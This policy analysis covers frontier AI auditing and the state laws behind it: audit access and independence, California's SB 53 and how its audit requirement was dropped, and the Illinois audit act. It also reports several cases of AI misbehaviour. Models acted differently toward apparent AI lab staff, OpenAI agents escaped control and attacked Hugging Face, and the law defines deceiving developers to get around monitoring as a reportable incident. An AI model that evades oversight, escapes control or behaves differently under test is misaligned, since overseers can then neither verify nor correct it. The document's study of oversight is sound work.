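An auditor needs versions of the model without safeguards, because tests of the safeguarded version can't show what would happen if a user got past them. The auditor also needs internal records and access to staff who can explain them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) examines how much access is enough, which is still an open question. If a company refuses access without good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an unfavourable conclusion, subject to arbitration.

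An early standard, AEF-1, requires much less. It is a voluntary checklist of minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence, access and transparency, issued by the AI Evaluator Forum, whose founding members include METR and AVERI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that AEF-1 does not require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who made the system. Brundage, whose AVERI colleagues helped write AEF-1, calls it an early "bronze standard".

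Companies and auditors both have secrets to protect. A company can make auditors work on its premises or on its own laptops, and can divide the most sensitive material among the auditors. The auditors must hide their tests from the company, which could otherwise train its models to pass them. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to keep the tests or train on them without permission. They also suggest that auditors put marker text in the tests, which would help detect any model later trained on them. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, have tried software that runs an evaluation inside a sealed computing environment and hides each side's material from the other. So far they have used it only on small models that are not in commercial use.

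Auditors also need records that staff made at the time of a decision, such as approval emails, decision logs and notes of how employees raised a concern with senior managers. Such records could have helped settle the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Auditors also need to write down a test's questions, measures and pass marks before they see any results, so that they can't later change the pass mark to suit the model.

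Independence rules would limit auditors' financial and employment ties to AI companies. A lead auditor could not own shares in the company being audited, but experts who own shares might work on a narrow technical part of the audit if they disclosed them. People moving between auditors and AI companies would have to wait before working on an audit involving their former employer. Boeing's experience illustrates the risk of relying on a company's own staff. The US aviation regulator let some Boeing employees certify work on its behalf, and 39% of them reported "undue pressure" from managers in internal surveys. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

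In other fields, people question an auditor's independence if one client provides more than about 10% or 15% of its fees. A firm that audited only frontier AI companies would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to keep each below 15%, which is more than half of the twelve companies that had published safety frameworks by December 2025. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI auditors might need a higher limit or clients from outside frontier AI.

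Financial rules also can't settle every doubt about independence. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have faced attacks over their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk.

Auditors with greater access to a company can find it harder to stay independent. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies to help verify that the industry was slowing down. At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and could publish their findings. Bank and nuclear regulators already embed staff, and Brundage and colleagues suggest doing the same to monitor AI companies continuously. Chiodo warned that auditors who have a desk at the company and enjoy its Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people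 who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

Amodei also wanted Anthropic to keep the right to remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Edwards expects commercial and political motives to influence those decisions. Under the audit proposal, the company could publish a summary, but the auditor would have to confirm that it was fair. An arbitrator could settle disputes about what to remove.

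Under an auditee-pays model, the company chooses and pays its auditor. In Gujarat, pollution auditors became far more accurate under a package of reforms that ended this arrangement. For AI, Brundage and colleagues list insurers, a regulator-run fund, business customers in regulated sectors and an industry levy as other sources of payment. They do not choose among these, but they wanted progress by the end of 2026. An AAL-3 auditor would have to be paid by someone other than the company it audits. Insurers have a reason to want accurate results, but the paper says that insurance suits the everyday risks of using AI better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* still described a system that relied on companies' own evaluations or on outside assessors they had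 selected. It proposed a clearinghouse to provide funding and accreditation.

Audit findings would also need an expiry rule. Auditors would state which model version, safety settings and form of release each finding covered, and the finding would lapse or be downgraded if these changed materially. They might examine governance once or twice a year, review each major release or incident, and use automated monitoring for settings that can change in minutes. But auditors have no accepted measure of how large a change must be before a finding lapses.

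Under the proposal, a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB would supervise auditors, and government would approve its standards. It would accredit auditors and inspect their work, and could fine them or withdraw their accreditation. It could inspect an audit by giving a second auditor the same access and checking whether both reached the same conclusion. To prevent one government or the industry from controlling the supervisor, several governments could appoint its board, with many members from outside both AI and auditing. The PCAOB lost most of its board members in 2025, which shows why control over appointments matters. Other groups have proposed rival bodies, which became part of the dispute over the White House accord.

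### How far the comparison with financial auditing holds

Brundage and colleagues compare the safety report that accompanies a model to a company's accounts, and its safety and security measures to internal controls. The comparison works well for controls that staff use often. Suppose a policy requires two managers to approve every request for access to model weights, and staff make 2,000 requests in a year. The auditor could pick 60 at random and check for both approvals. If 5% of all requests lacked an approval, a sample of 60 would contain no failures only about 4.6% of the time, so a clean sample would be good evidence that the control usually works. Auditors could sample release checklists, access logs and escalation records similarly.

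A control that usually works may still be inadequate, because a single theft of the weights could be a disaster, whereas a few wrongly recorded sales would hardly matter to an investor in a pump maker. If one of the 2,000 requests came from the thief, a random sample of 60 would have only a 3% chance of including it.

Major releases raise a different problem, because a company might have only six in a year. The auditor could check them all, but six releases without a failure would be weak evidence about the next one. A release procedure that failed one time in five would still have a 26% chance of producing six in a row without a failure.

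The comparison with financial audits is weakest for the claim that a model is below a danger threshold. This is a single judgement, so there is no set of similar judgements to sample. An auditor could sample the test logs to confirm that staff ran the tests and copied the scores correctly, but would still have to decide whether those tests could have revealed the danger. METR had to make a judgement of this kind even with extensive access at Anthropic.

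Financial auditors also assess single judgements. A bank must estimate how much it will lose on its loans, and its auditor can examine the bank's method, make a separate estimate and later see how many borrowers default. An AI auditor can do the first two, but has no long record of catastrophes to compare with the company's predictions, whereas the bank's auditor has years of past defaults. Accounting standards also set out what the bank's estimate must cover, while AI companies wrote their thresholds themselves.

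AI auditors have no settled standard for what is adequate. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no criteria for frontier AI audits are both universally accepted and detailed enough. The Frontier Model Forum says that assessors lack technical standards for testing dangerous abilities and therefore design their studies differently, so their results are hard to compare. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* counted more than 28 approaches to auditing AI, aimed at 33 different qualities. Over 66% of the audits it covered were concepts or proposals, and more than half of the documents did not specify the auditor's role.

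For now, an auditor could conclude that a company followed its release procedure or made a true statement about its tests. If the auditor judged the company's safeguards "adequate", other experts might reject the criteria. In *Show Your Work*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights urges states to set substantive standards for safety frameworks. Brundage and colleagues treat standard-setting as separate from auditing, but auditors would need those standards before they could determine whether safeguards are adequate, which is the question that matters most to the public.

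### Objections and replies

Critics often complain that audits turn safety into paperwork. For example, auditors for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, check that management processes exist but not whether staff understand what they are doing, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. The paper says nobody had proposed auditing staff's understanding, a gap that will matter more as AI does more of the research.

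Brundage and colleagues accept that audits risk becoming box-ticking. They want auditors to choose their own methods, change the scope when something looks wrong and attack the safeguards as a real intruder would. This should make an audit harder to game, but if auditors have too much freedom, a company can look for a lenient auditor. A supervisor could limit that by comparing auditors' work, once it had standards for doing so.

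Audits might also do harm by making people overconfident. To prevent this, the proposal would require every report to state its assurance level, exclusions and assumptions, so that nobody mistakes three weeks of tests for a guarantee. However, carefully worded opinions have not closed the expectation gap in financial auditing. The proposal may create a similar gap by calling AAL-1 work an audit, since its authors concede that some standards in other fields would not count it as one. Calling it a review would be safer.

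The shortage of experts is a harder objection to answer. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside assessment of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs someone to match every role in the development team. If each audit team had 20 people, auditing twelve companies at once would take 240 people, perhaps most of the field.

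The proposed remedy for the shortage of qualified auditors is to pair specialist evaluators with large firms, as GovAI's researchers suggested for compliance reviews, and to train academics who already have the technical skills. The growth of product-testing laboratories suggests that steady demand can eventually create a supply of qualified testers. Brundage and colleagues think broad coverage is probably achievable at the lower levels but not at the highest. They also warn that auditors might refuse the riskiest clients for fear of lawsuits. They favour limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, as long as the auditor, the developer or both remain liable.

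The proposal's cost estimates, which are very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels. These sums are well below Enron's audit fee in 2000 and should be manageable for a large AI company, but the cost of even an AAL-1 audit could deter a small one from launching a product. The proposal would therefore match the level of assurance to the risk. Costs might also fall as auditors automated more of the work.

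The risk of leaks also grows with the assurance level, because the auditor needs to see more. Secure rooms and background checks already protect sensitive information when one company considers buying another. They offer less protection against an auditor who works for several AI companies and remembers what each is doing. Cryptographic methods could in principle reduce this risk by letting a company prove a fact about a model without revealing the model, but they are not yet efficient enough to use at scale.

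AI companies can also change their models faster than auditors can examine them. With expiry rules, readers would at least know when a finding no longer applied. Automated tools might detect some changes by checking a model's answers, but researchers have done little work on whether such tools could reliably spot a new filter or a change to the model's standing instructions.

Even an unchanged model may behave differently for an auditor. In August 2026, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce reported that frontier models answered the same task differently depending on who the user appeared to be. The average effect was small, but the models tended to be more cautious with people who appeared to work at AI laboratories. Older models' reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says this is no longer visible in newer models. Chiodo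 wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it does not expect a test. Steinhardt doubts that having people check random samples of ordinary use would be enough, because such checks can't reveal a new problem before it happens.

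## California's SB 53: publication and reporting without a required audit

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but not to hire an auditor. An earlier draft would have required yearly audits from 2030. Senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill, formally called the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) describes its rules as "commonsense guardrails" that leave room for innovation.

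### Who the law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later rounds of training. At 500 trillion useful operations a second each, 25,000 chips would take about 93 days to reach that total.

Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic report with each release, report serious incidents, follow the whistleblower rules and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk.

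The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The definition also does not cover emotional dependence on AI, which Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine.

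### What companies must publish and report

A large frontier developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including setting danger thresholds and testing for them, applying safeguards, reviewing those safeguards before a release or extensive internal use, protecting unreleased model weights, using outside assessors, and responding to incidents. The company must also explain how it manages the risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

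When a frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card can serve as this report.

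Companies may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the unredacted text for five years, so an investigator could later compare it with the published version.

Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a private summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. They do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are the only regular filings that cover models a company uses but has not released, and they are exempt from California's public records law.

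A frontier developer also has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Four kinds of event qualify:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to model weights, and this results in death or injury;
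- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

SB 53 also protects some employees who have reasonable cause to believe that their company has broken the law, or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. The company may not punish them for reporting this to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager, or use a contract to stop them from reporting it. An employee who sues must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous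 internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed that a required test was never run would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility.

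Only the attorney general can seek penalties for breaches of the publication and reporting rules, by bringing a civil case. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million for each one. The penalties apply only to large frontier developers, although smaller ones have some of the same duties. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in $1 million about every 18 hours, so bad publicity and the prospect of handing over documents in court are probably stronger deterrents than a single fine.

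### How a company's own framework becomes binding

Two clauses let the attorney general enforce what companies say about safety. The first requires a large developer to comply with its own framework. Before SB 53, a company that broke its safety policy faced mainly criticism. Now, if a company's framework requires biological-weapons tests before every release and the company skips them, the attorney general can seek a penalty without proving that the model was dangerous or hurt anyone.

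The other clause bars a developer from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they have implemented and complied with their framework. The ban exempts only statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so a company that sincerely repeated a claim without checking test results that plainly contradicted it might still be liable.

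The hypothetical company that followed its framework but wrongly stated that outside biologists had tested the released version of its model could face a penalty under SB 53 for the false statement. It would face no penalty for its filter, which a skilled attacker could defeat in an afternoon, because the law sets no standard for filters. The other hypothetical company ran its tests two days late and reported the delay accurately. It could face a penalty for breaking its framework, even though its filter met a government institute's standard.

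The company still writes the framework and can weaken it. If Anthropic's promise to pause development had been in its SB 53 framework, the company could lawfully have removed it by publishing the new text and its reasons on time. The clause also gives lawyers a reason to keep the framework short and cautious. Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a separate document with the law in mind and kept another safety policy alongside it, so some of their promises may fall outside the duty to comply.

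The ban on misleading statements is broader, because it covers what a developer says about managing catastrophic risk in any document. A company could therefore break the law by claiming to follow a voluntary policy while ignoring it. But the attorney general would need evidence of what the company had done, and would have to show that this contradicted what it had said. That can depend on a single phrase, as it did in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

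### How the audit requirement disappeared

Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to hire an independent auditor to check their compliance with the law, and created a state board to set auditing standards. Newsom vetoed it in 2024, arguing that a law focused only on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, and that California should base its rules on empirical evidence.

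Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, recommended an approach called "trust but verify". The group supported more transparency but thought it insufficient, because companies can disclose only what they know, and developers do not fully understand the risks of such a new technology. Outside assessors could find problems that developers had missed, because there are many more of them, they have more varied backgrounds, and they can be free of commercial ties to the company.

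SB 53 did not require an audit when it came before the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection on 16 July 2025. The committee's analysis for the hearing, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), records that Wiener agreed to add one. From 2030, an independent auditor would judge every year whether each large developer had complied with its safety protocol (the draft's name for a framework) and whether the protocol was clear enough to support meaningful conclusions about the company's practices. The developer would have to give the auditor all the information needed to judge compliance.

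The check on clarity could have discouraged phrases such as "as appropriate", which Stelling and colleagues found throughout companies' frameworks. But the auditor would still have measured the company mainly against its own rules. The public would have learned little about any one company, because the developer would have kept the full audit report and sent the attorney general a summary, which the draft exempted from public records. The attorney general would have published only anonymised, aggregated information.

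The committee compared companies that assess themselves to students grading their own exams. It delayed the audit requirement until 2030 because commenters on the experts' draft report had warned that the field was immature and lacked evaluation standards. The committee thought four years would give the auditing market time to develop.

The requirement lasted less than two months. The version of the bill dated 5 September no longer contained it. In its second analysis, also called *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) and prepared for a hearing on 11 September, the committee explained that the bill had become narrower "to address opposition concerns". Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The audit was one of many concessions:

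| | Drafts in summer 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | Over $100 million | Over $500 million |
| Outside evaluators | Company publishes their results, access and independence, and any limits it placed on them | Company summarises how far they were involved |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Company publishes them | Company sends summaries to the state in confidence |
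| Loss of control of a model | Company reports it if it causes death, injury or property damage | Company reports it if it causes death or injury |
| Model crosses one of the company's danger thresholds for the first time | Company reports it | No duty to report it as an incident |
| Special whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees responsible for the risk of critical incidents |
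| Maximum penalty per violation | $10 million | $1 million |

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations still wanted changes. They told the committee that a $1 million penalty was excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation. They also feared that hackers or foreign governments might obtain the reports sent to the state.

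Under the final law, a company can release a model without any outside evaluation. Its framework must describe its approach to using third parties, and its release report must summarise the extent of their involvement, which may be none. A company that does use an evaluator need not explain the terms of the evaluation. Outsiders know the limits on METR's reviews because METR disclosed them. The July draft would have required the companies to disclose such limits themselves.

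Removing contractors from the whistleblower rules also excludes outside auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses), as the committee pointed out. If a METR reviewer told the attorney general that a company had supplied false evidence, SB 53 would not protect the reviewer from losing access to the company's models. California left the question of who should audit AI to other bills, including SB 813 and AB 1405.

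### The first year

The law has led companies to publish new documents, including Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. The private filings are harder to assess. The state does not have to publish its first anonymised reports on incidents and whistleblower complaints until 1 January 2027. By that date, the Department of Technology must also recommend whether to change the definitions of the models and companies that the law covers.

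The break-in at Hugging Face exposed a large gap in the incident rules. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes soon after OpenAI, and that none of them triggered SB 53. The public learned about the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

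The attack could fall outside the law because an escape that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion in damage counts only if the model deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The July draft would have covered a loss of control that damaged property, including intangible property, so the attack might well have qualified. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Wiener considers this gap a mistake. By late August OpenAI also wanted a stronger law, saying SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

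Even with a lower reporting threshold, a company with poor monitoring might have nothing to report, because the 15-day deadline starts only when the developer discovers an incident. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta began investigating OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. Bonta sued the company on 16 November 2026. The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53.

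Some of the allegations closely resemble breaches of SB 53. The state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public by claiming that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, when it had allegedly spent several weeks ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that the company failed to follow its own internal policies, though these may differ from its published framework. California's unfair competition law covers business practices that are illegal under other statutes, so the state could still use a breach of SB 53 to support its case.

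Bonta is using the older laws to ask a court to order OpenAI to remedy the danger as well as pay penalties. SB 53 provides only for penalties when a company breaches its publication and reporting rules. It also leaves other legal duties in place, so complying with it would not protect OpenAI from this suit.

The complaint also says the state had trouble getting evidence. According to the state, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. OpenAI allegedly answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The state still has to prove this, but if it is true, an official with legal powers struggled to obtain records of past incidents, which Brundage and colleagues would give an auditor at AAL-2.

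### The case for "trust but verify"

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before choosing stricter rules. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, also worked on the 2025 California report. Acting too early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm. Singer and colleagues argue that SB 53 eases this dilemma. Companies have much of the technical expertise, so they design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies can check their claims. Lawmakers can then use what the state learns when they write later laws.

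Some contributors to the report now work for organisations with a direct interest in the law. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is at Anthropic, Michael Chen is at California's Office of Emergency Services, and Dean Ball, who advised on the report, is at OpenAI.

The Carnegie report presents SB 53 as incomplete. Singer and colleagues want California to develop the field of outside evaluation, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which could sharply accelerate progress. The law's effect will depend heavily on how officials apply it, including how detailed they expect frameworks to be and how they decide which incident reports need urgent attention.

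SB 53 gives the state few ways to verify companies' claims. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but the law gives it no power to inspect a company or order an outside test. ARI, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough."

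A legislator could accept this criticism and still think disclosure is enough for now. In September 2026, no standard for a rigorous AI audit existed yet. If California had required audits immediately, companies could have chosen lenient auditors, and the public might have trusted the results too much. Even the committee that wanted audits was willing to wait until 2030. In the meantime, researchers could use published frameworks and release reports to compare companies' methods and work out which ones a future standard should require.

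Disclosure backed by law also has advantages over voluntary publication. Anthropic, which supported the bill, told the committee that without it, competition could lead companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. SB 53 makes such cuts harder for large developers but lets them choose their own technical methods. A company that lies risks a penalty, and an employee who knows about the lie can report it. California could also close the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed by changing the definition of an incident, without requiring audits.

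This is a good case against requiring auditors to judge every safeguard before anyone has agreed what counts as adequate. It is less persuasive for simple factual claims, such as whether a company ran a test before a release or which version of a model an evaluator received. Existing reviewers could check those claims from dated records. Companies also cannot disclose problems they have missed, and OpenAI missed one when its agents attacked Hugging Face. A reviewer who examined OpenAI's monitoring beforehand might have found the weakness, but under the July draft the first required audit would have been more than three years away.

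## The 2026 audit laws in Illinois and California

In July 2026, Illinois adopted the kind of audit requirement that California had removed from SB 53. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July. The bill had passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to MeriTalk SLG. On 9 September, Governor Newsom of California signed two AI auditing laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate auditors but do not require frontier developers to hire them.

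New York lawmakers also considered requiring a yearly audit in the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, but the amended law does not require one. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as an obligation "with no analog in California or New York law."

### The yearly audit in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses SB 53's definition of a large frontier developer, including its $500 million revenue threshold. Most of the other duties also follow California's, but developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened, while SB 53 allows 15 days. Illinois copied California's definition of such an incident, so its law probably wouldn't have covered the break-in at Hugging Face either.

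From 1 January 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. A company that first qualifies as large after that date has 90 days before the duty applies. Illinois's requirement to have a framework takes effect on the same day as the audit requirement, so an auditor starting in January 2028 would have almost no record of compliance with the framework to examine. The act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first public report could arrive well after that January.

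The company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not make the fee depend on the result. The auditor must have shown that it can do the work competently, including by having employed or contracted people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could meet this condition by bringing in specialists.

These rules leave some familiar conflicts of interest in place. The act does not define "financial interest", which clearly covers shares but may not cover consulting contracts like those that earned Arthur Andersen more from Enron than the audit did. The act also does not require companies to change auditors after a set number of years. Even under a ban on paying for a favourable result, auditors still hope to keep the client next year, and the researchers in Gujarat thought this gave auditors a reason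 to please the plants.

The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the act. The company can require the auditor to read documents on its premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying. The act does not mention staff interviews or access to the models. An auditor could argue that both are necessary, but a company that wanted to limit the audit to documents could argue that a model is not "material".

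The auditor's report must state whether the company has substantially complied and describe and explain any material deviations. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, list the people who worked on the audit and their conflicts of interest, and describe the methods and information they used. The lead auditor signs it.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the full report. It sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Both can ask for access to the report, but the company may still make the redactions the act permits. California's failed 2024 bill, *SB 1047*, would have let that state's attorney general read the unredacted version. Illinois officials might obtain an unredacted copy in other ways, since the act exempts any such copy they hold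 from public records requests.

Only the attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company can be penalized for failing to have an audit or for breaking its own framework. An honest audit report could therefore give the attorney general evidence against the company that paid for it. This makes the audit more useful to the state, but it also gives the company a reason to look for a lenient auditor and promise less in its framework. The act sets no penalty for auditors who do careless work.

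### Adherence to the framework, not adequacy of the safeguards

The Illinois auditor mainly tests whether the company did what it said it would do. The criteria come from Section 10 of the act, which requires the company to write and follow a framework, publish a report with each release, send the state summaries of the risks from its internal use of models, and avoid misleading statements. Section 10 lists ten subjects that the framework must cover, including the protection of model weights, but does not set a level of protection. The auditor could call a company compliant for describing its security measures and carrying them out, even if a capable thief could still steal the weights.

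An Illinois auditor should report the hypothetical company's false statement about the outside biologists, because Section 10 bans such statements. But the act contains no standard by which the auditor could fail the company's filter, even though a skilled attacker could defeat it in an afternoon.

Two parts of the audit come closer to judging the safeguards. A framework must describe how the company reviews whether its protections are adequate before a release, so the auditor could report that staff had skipped the review. When assessing internal controls, the auditor must also consider whether the company has given the senior people in charge real power, which could reveal that other managers routinely ignore a safety officer. In both cases, though, the auditor would be checking the company's process for making a judgement, and the company could follow that process and still make a bad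 judgement.

The act does not define "substantially complied" or "material". Financial auditors can express materiality as a sum of money, but safety tests have no common unit. An auditor might reasonably treat the three-day delay that Anthropic reported in 2024 as immaterial. To decide whether the missing elicitation techniques that Anthropic also reported were material, the auditor would need to estimate how much their absence changed the test results.

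The audit would also not stop companies from making vague promises, because Illinois has no equivalent of the clarity test in the July 2025 draft of SB 53. If a framework requires outside testing only "as appropriate", the auditor may have to accept the company's view that testing was not appropriate.

The audit also excludes the duties in other sections of the act, including the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and the protections for whistleblowers. An auditor could still examine the company's procedure for detecting incidents, because the framework has to describe one. The act does not specify an assurance level, so a few weeks of reading documents and a year of intensive testing might both count as an audit. Readers could, however, compare the methods in the published reports.

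### California's verification organisations

According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the March 2025 version of SB 813 would have given developers immunity from civil claims over harm caused by an AI model if a private body designated by the attorney general had certified the model. By the summer of 2026, Senator Jerry McNerney had replaced this with a plan for a state commission on AI standards. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes two tiers of standards that the commission would have written. The lower tier would have covered compliance with state law. The higher tier would have included criteria that the Illinois auditor lacks, for judging whether safeguards were adequate and whether the remaining risk was appropriate.

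The final law has neither the commission nor the two tiers. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces its text. California's Government Operations Agency will designate expert auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs). An IVO must have demonstrated expertise in assessing AI systems' risks and in choosing the measurements and methods for doing so. By 1 January 2028, the agency must publish the criteria for designation and develop procedures for suspending or removing it. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

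Applicants will propose their own tests and methods. The agency must consider whether each applicant has enough technical experts, manages conflicts of interest and remains free of control by the companies it assesses. A company may pay an IVO at market rates, but not on terms that depend on the result. Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding.

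An IVO could therefore assess risk itself, which is more than the Illinois auditor has to do. But SB 813 expressly does not require anyone to engage an IVO or undergo a covered AI audit as a condition of developing, deploying or operating AI in California. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls it a "voluntary flexible framework".

Companies may have one practical reason to volunteer. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court may treat an audit done to a standard identified under the law as relevant but not conclusive evidence, so a good audit could help a developer show that it had taken care. The immunity in the first version went much further, because a certificate from a lenient private body might have blocked a victim's claim altogether.

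### California's registry and rules for auditors

AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, covers a wider group of auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the bill defines a covered AI audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems for an AI system or model "that are necessary for compliance with state law." The Government Operations Agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a covered AI audit without registering.

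If a developer hired a firm in 2030 to check whether the developer was following its SB 53 framework, the firm would probably need to register, because state law requires the developer to follow that framework. If the developer asked METR whether the argument in a risk report was sound, METR might not need to register, since no California law sets a standard for the argument. It is less clear whether a firm would need to register for an audit done only for Illinois. "State law" in a California statute presumably means California's law, but the two states' duties overlap so much that one audit could easily serve both.

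To register, auditors list the California laws they audit against, their certifications, the standards they apply and the basis for any claims about the accuracy of their methods. The law does not require an examination, and the agency must tell the public that registration is not an endorsement. The registry will therefore help customers identify auditors and complain about them, but it won't show which ones are good.

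The conduct rules are more demanding:

- Auditors may not take on a client if a financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, although they may accept reasonable pay for the audit.
- They may not audit systems or controls that they helped to design or run.
- Nobody working on an audit may seek or accept a job with the client during it.
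- Firms may not assign a person who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
- Firms must keep the evidence behind their results for at least ten years, and may not punish employees who report the firm's own violations to the authorities.

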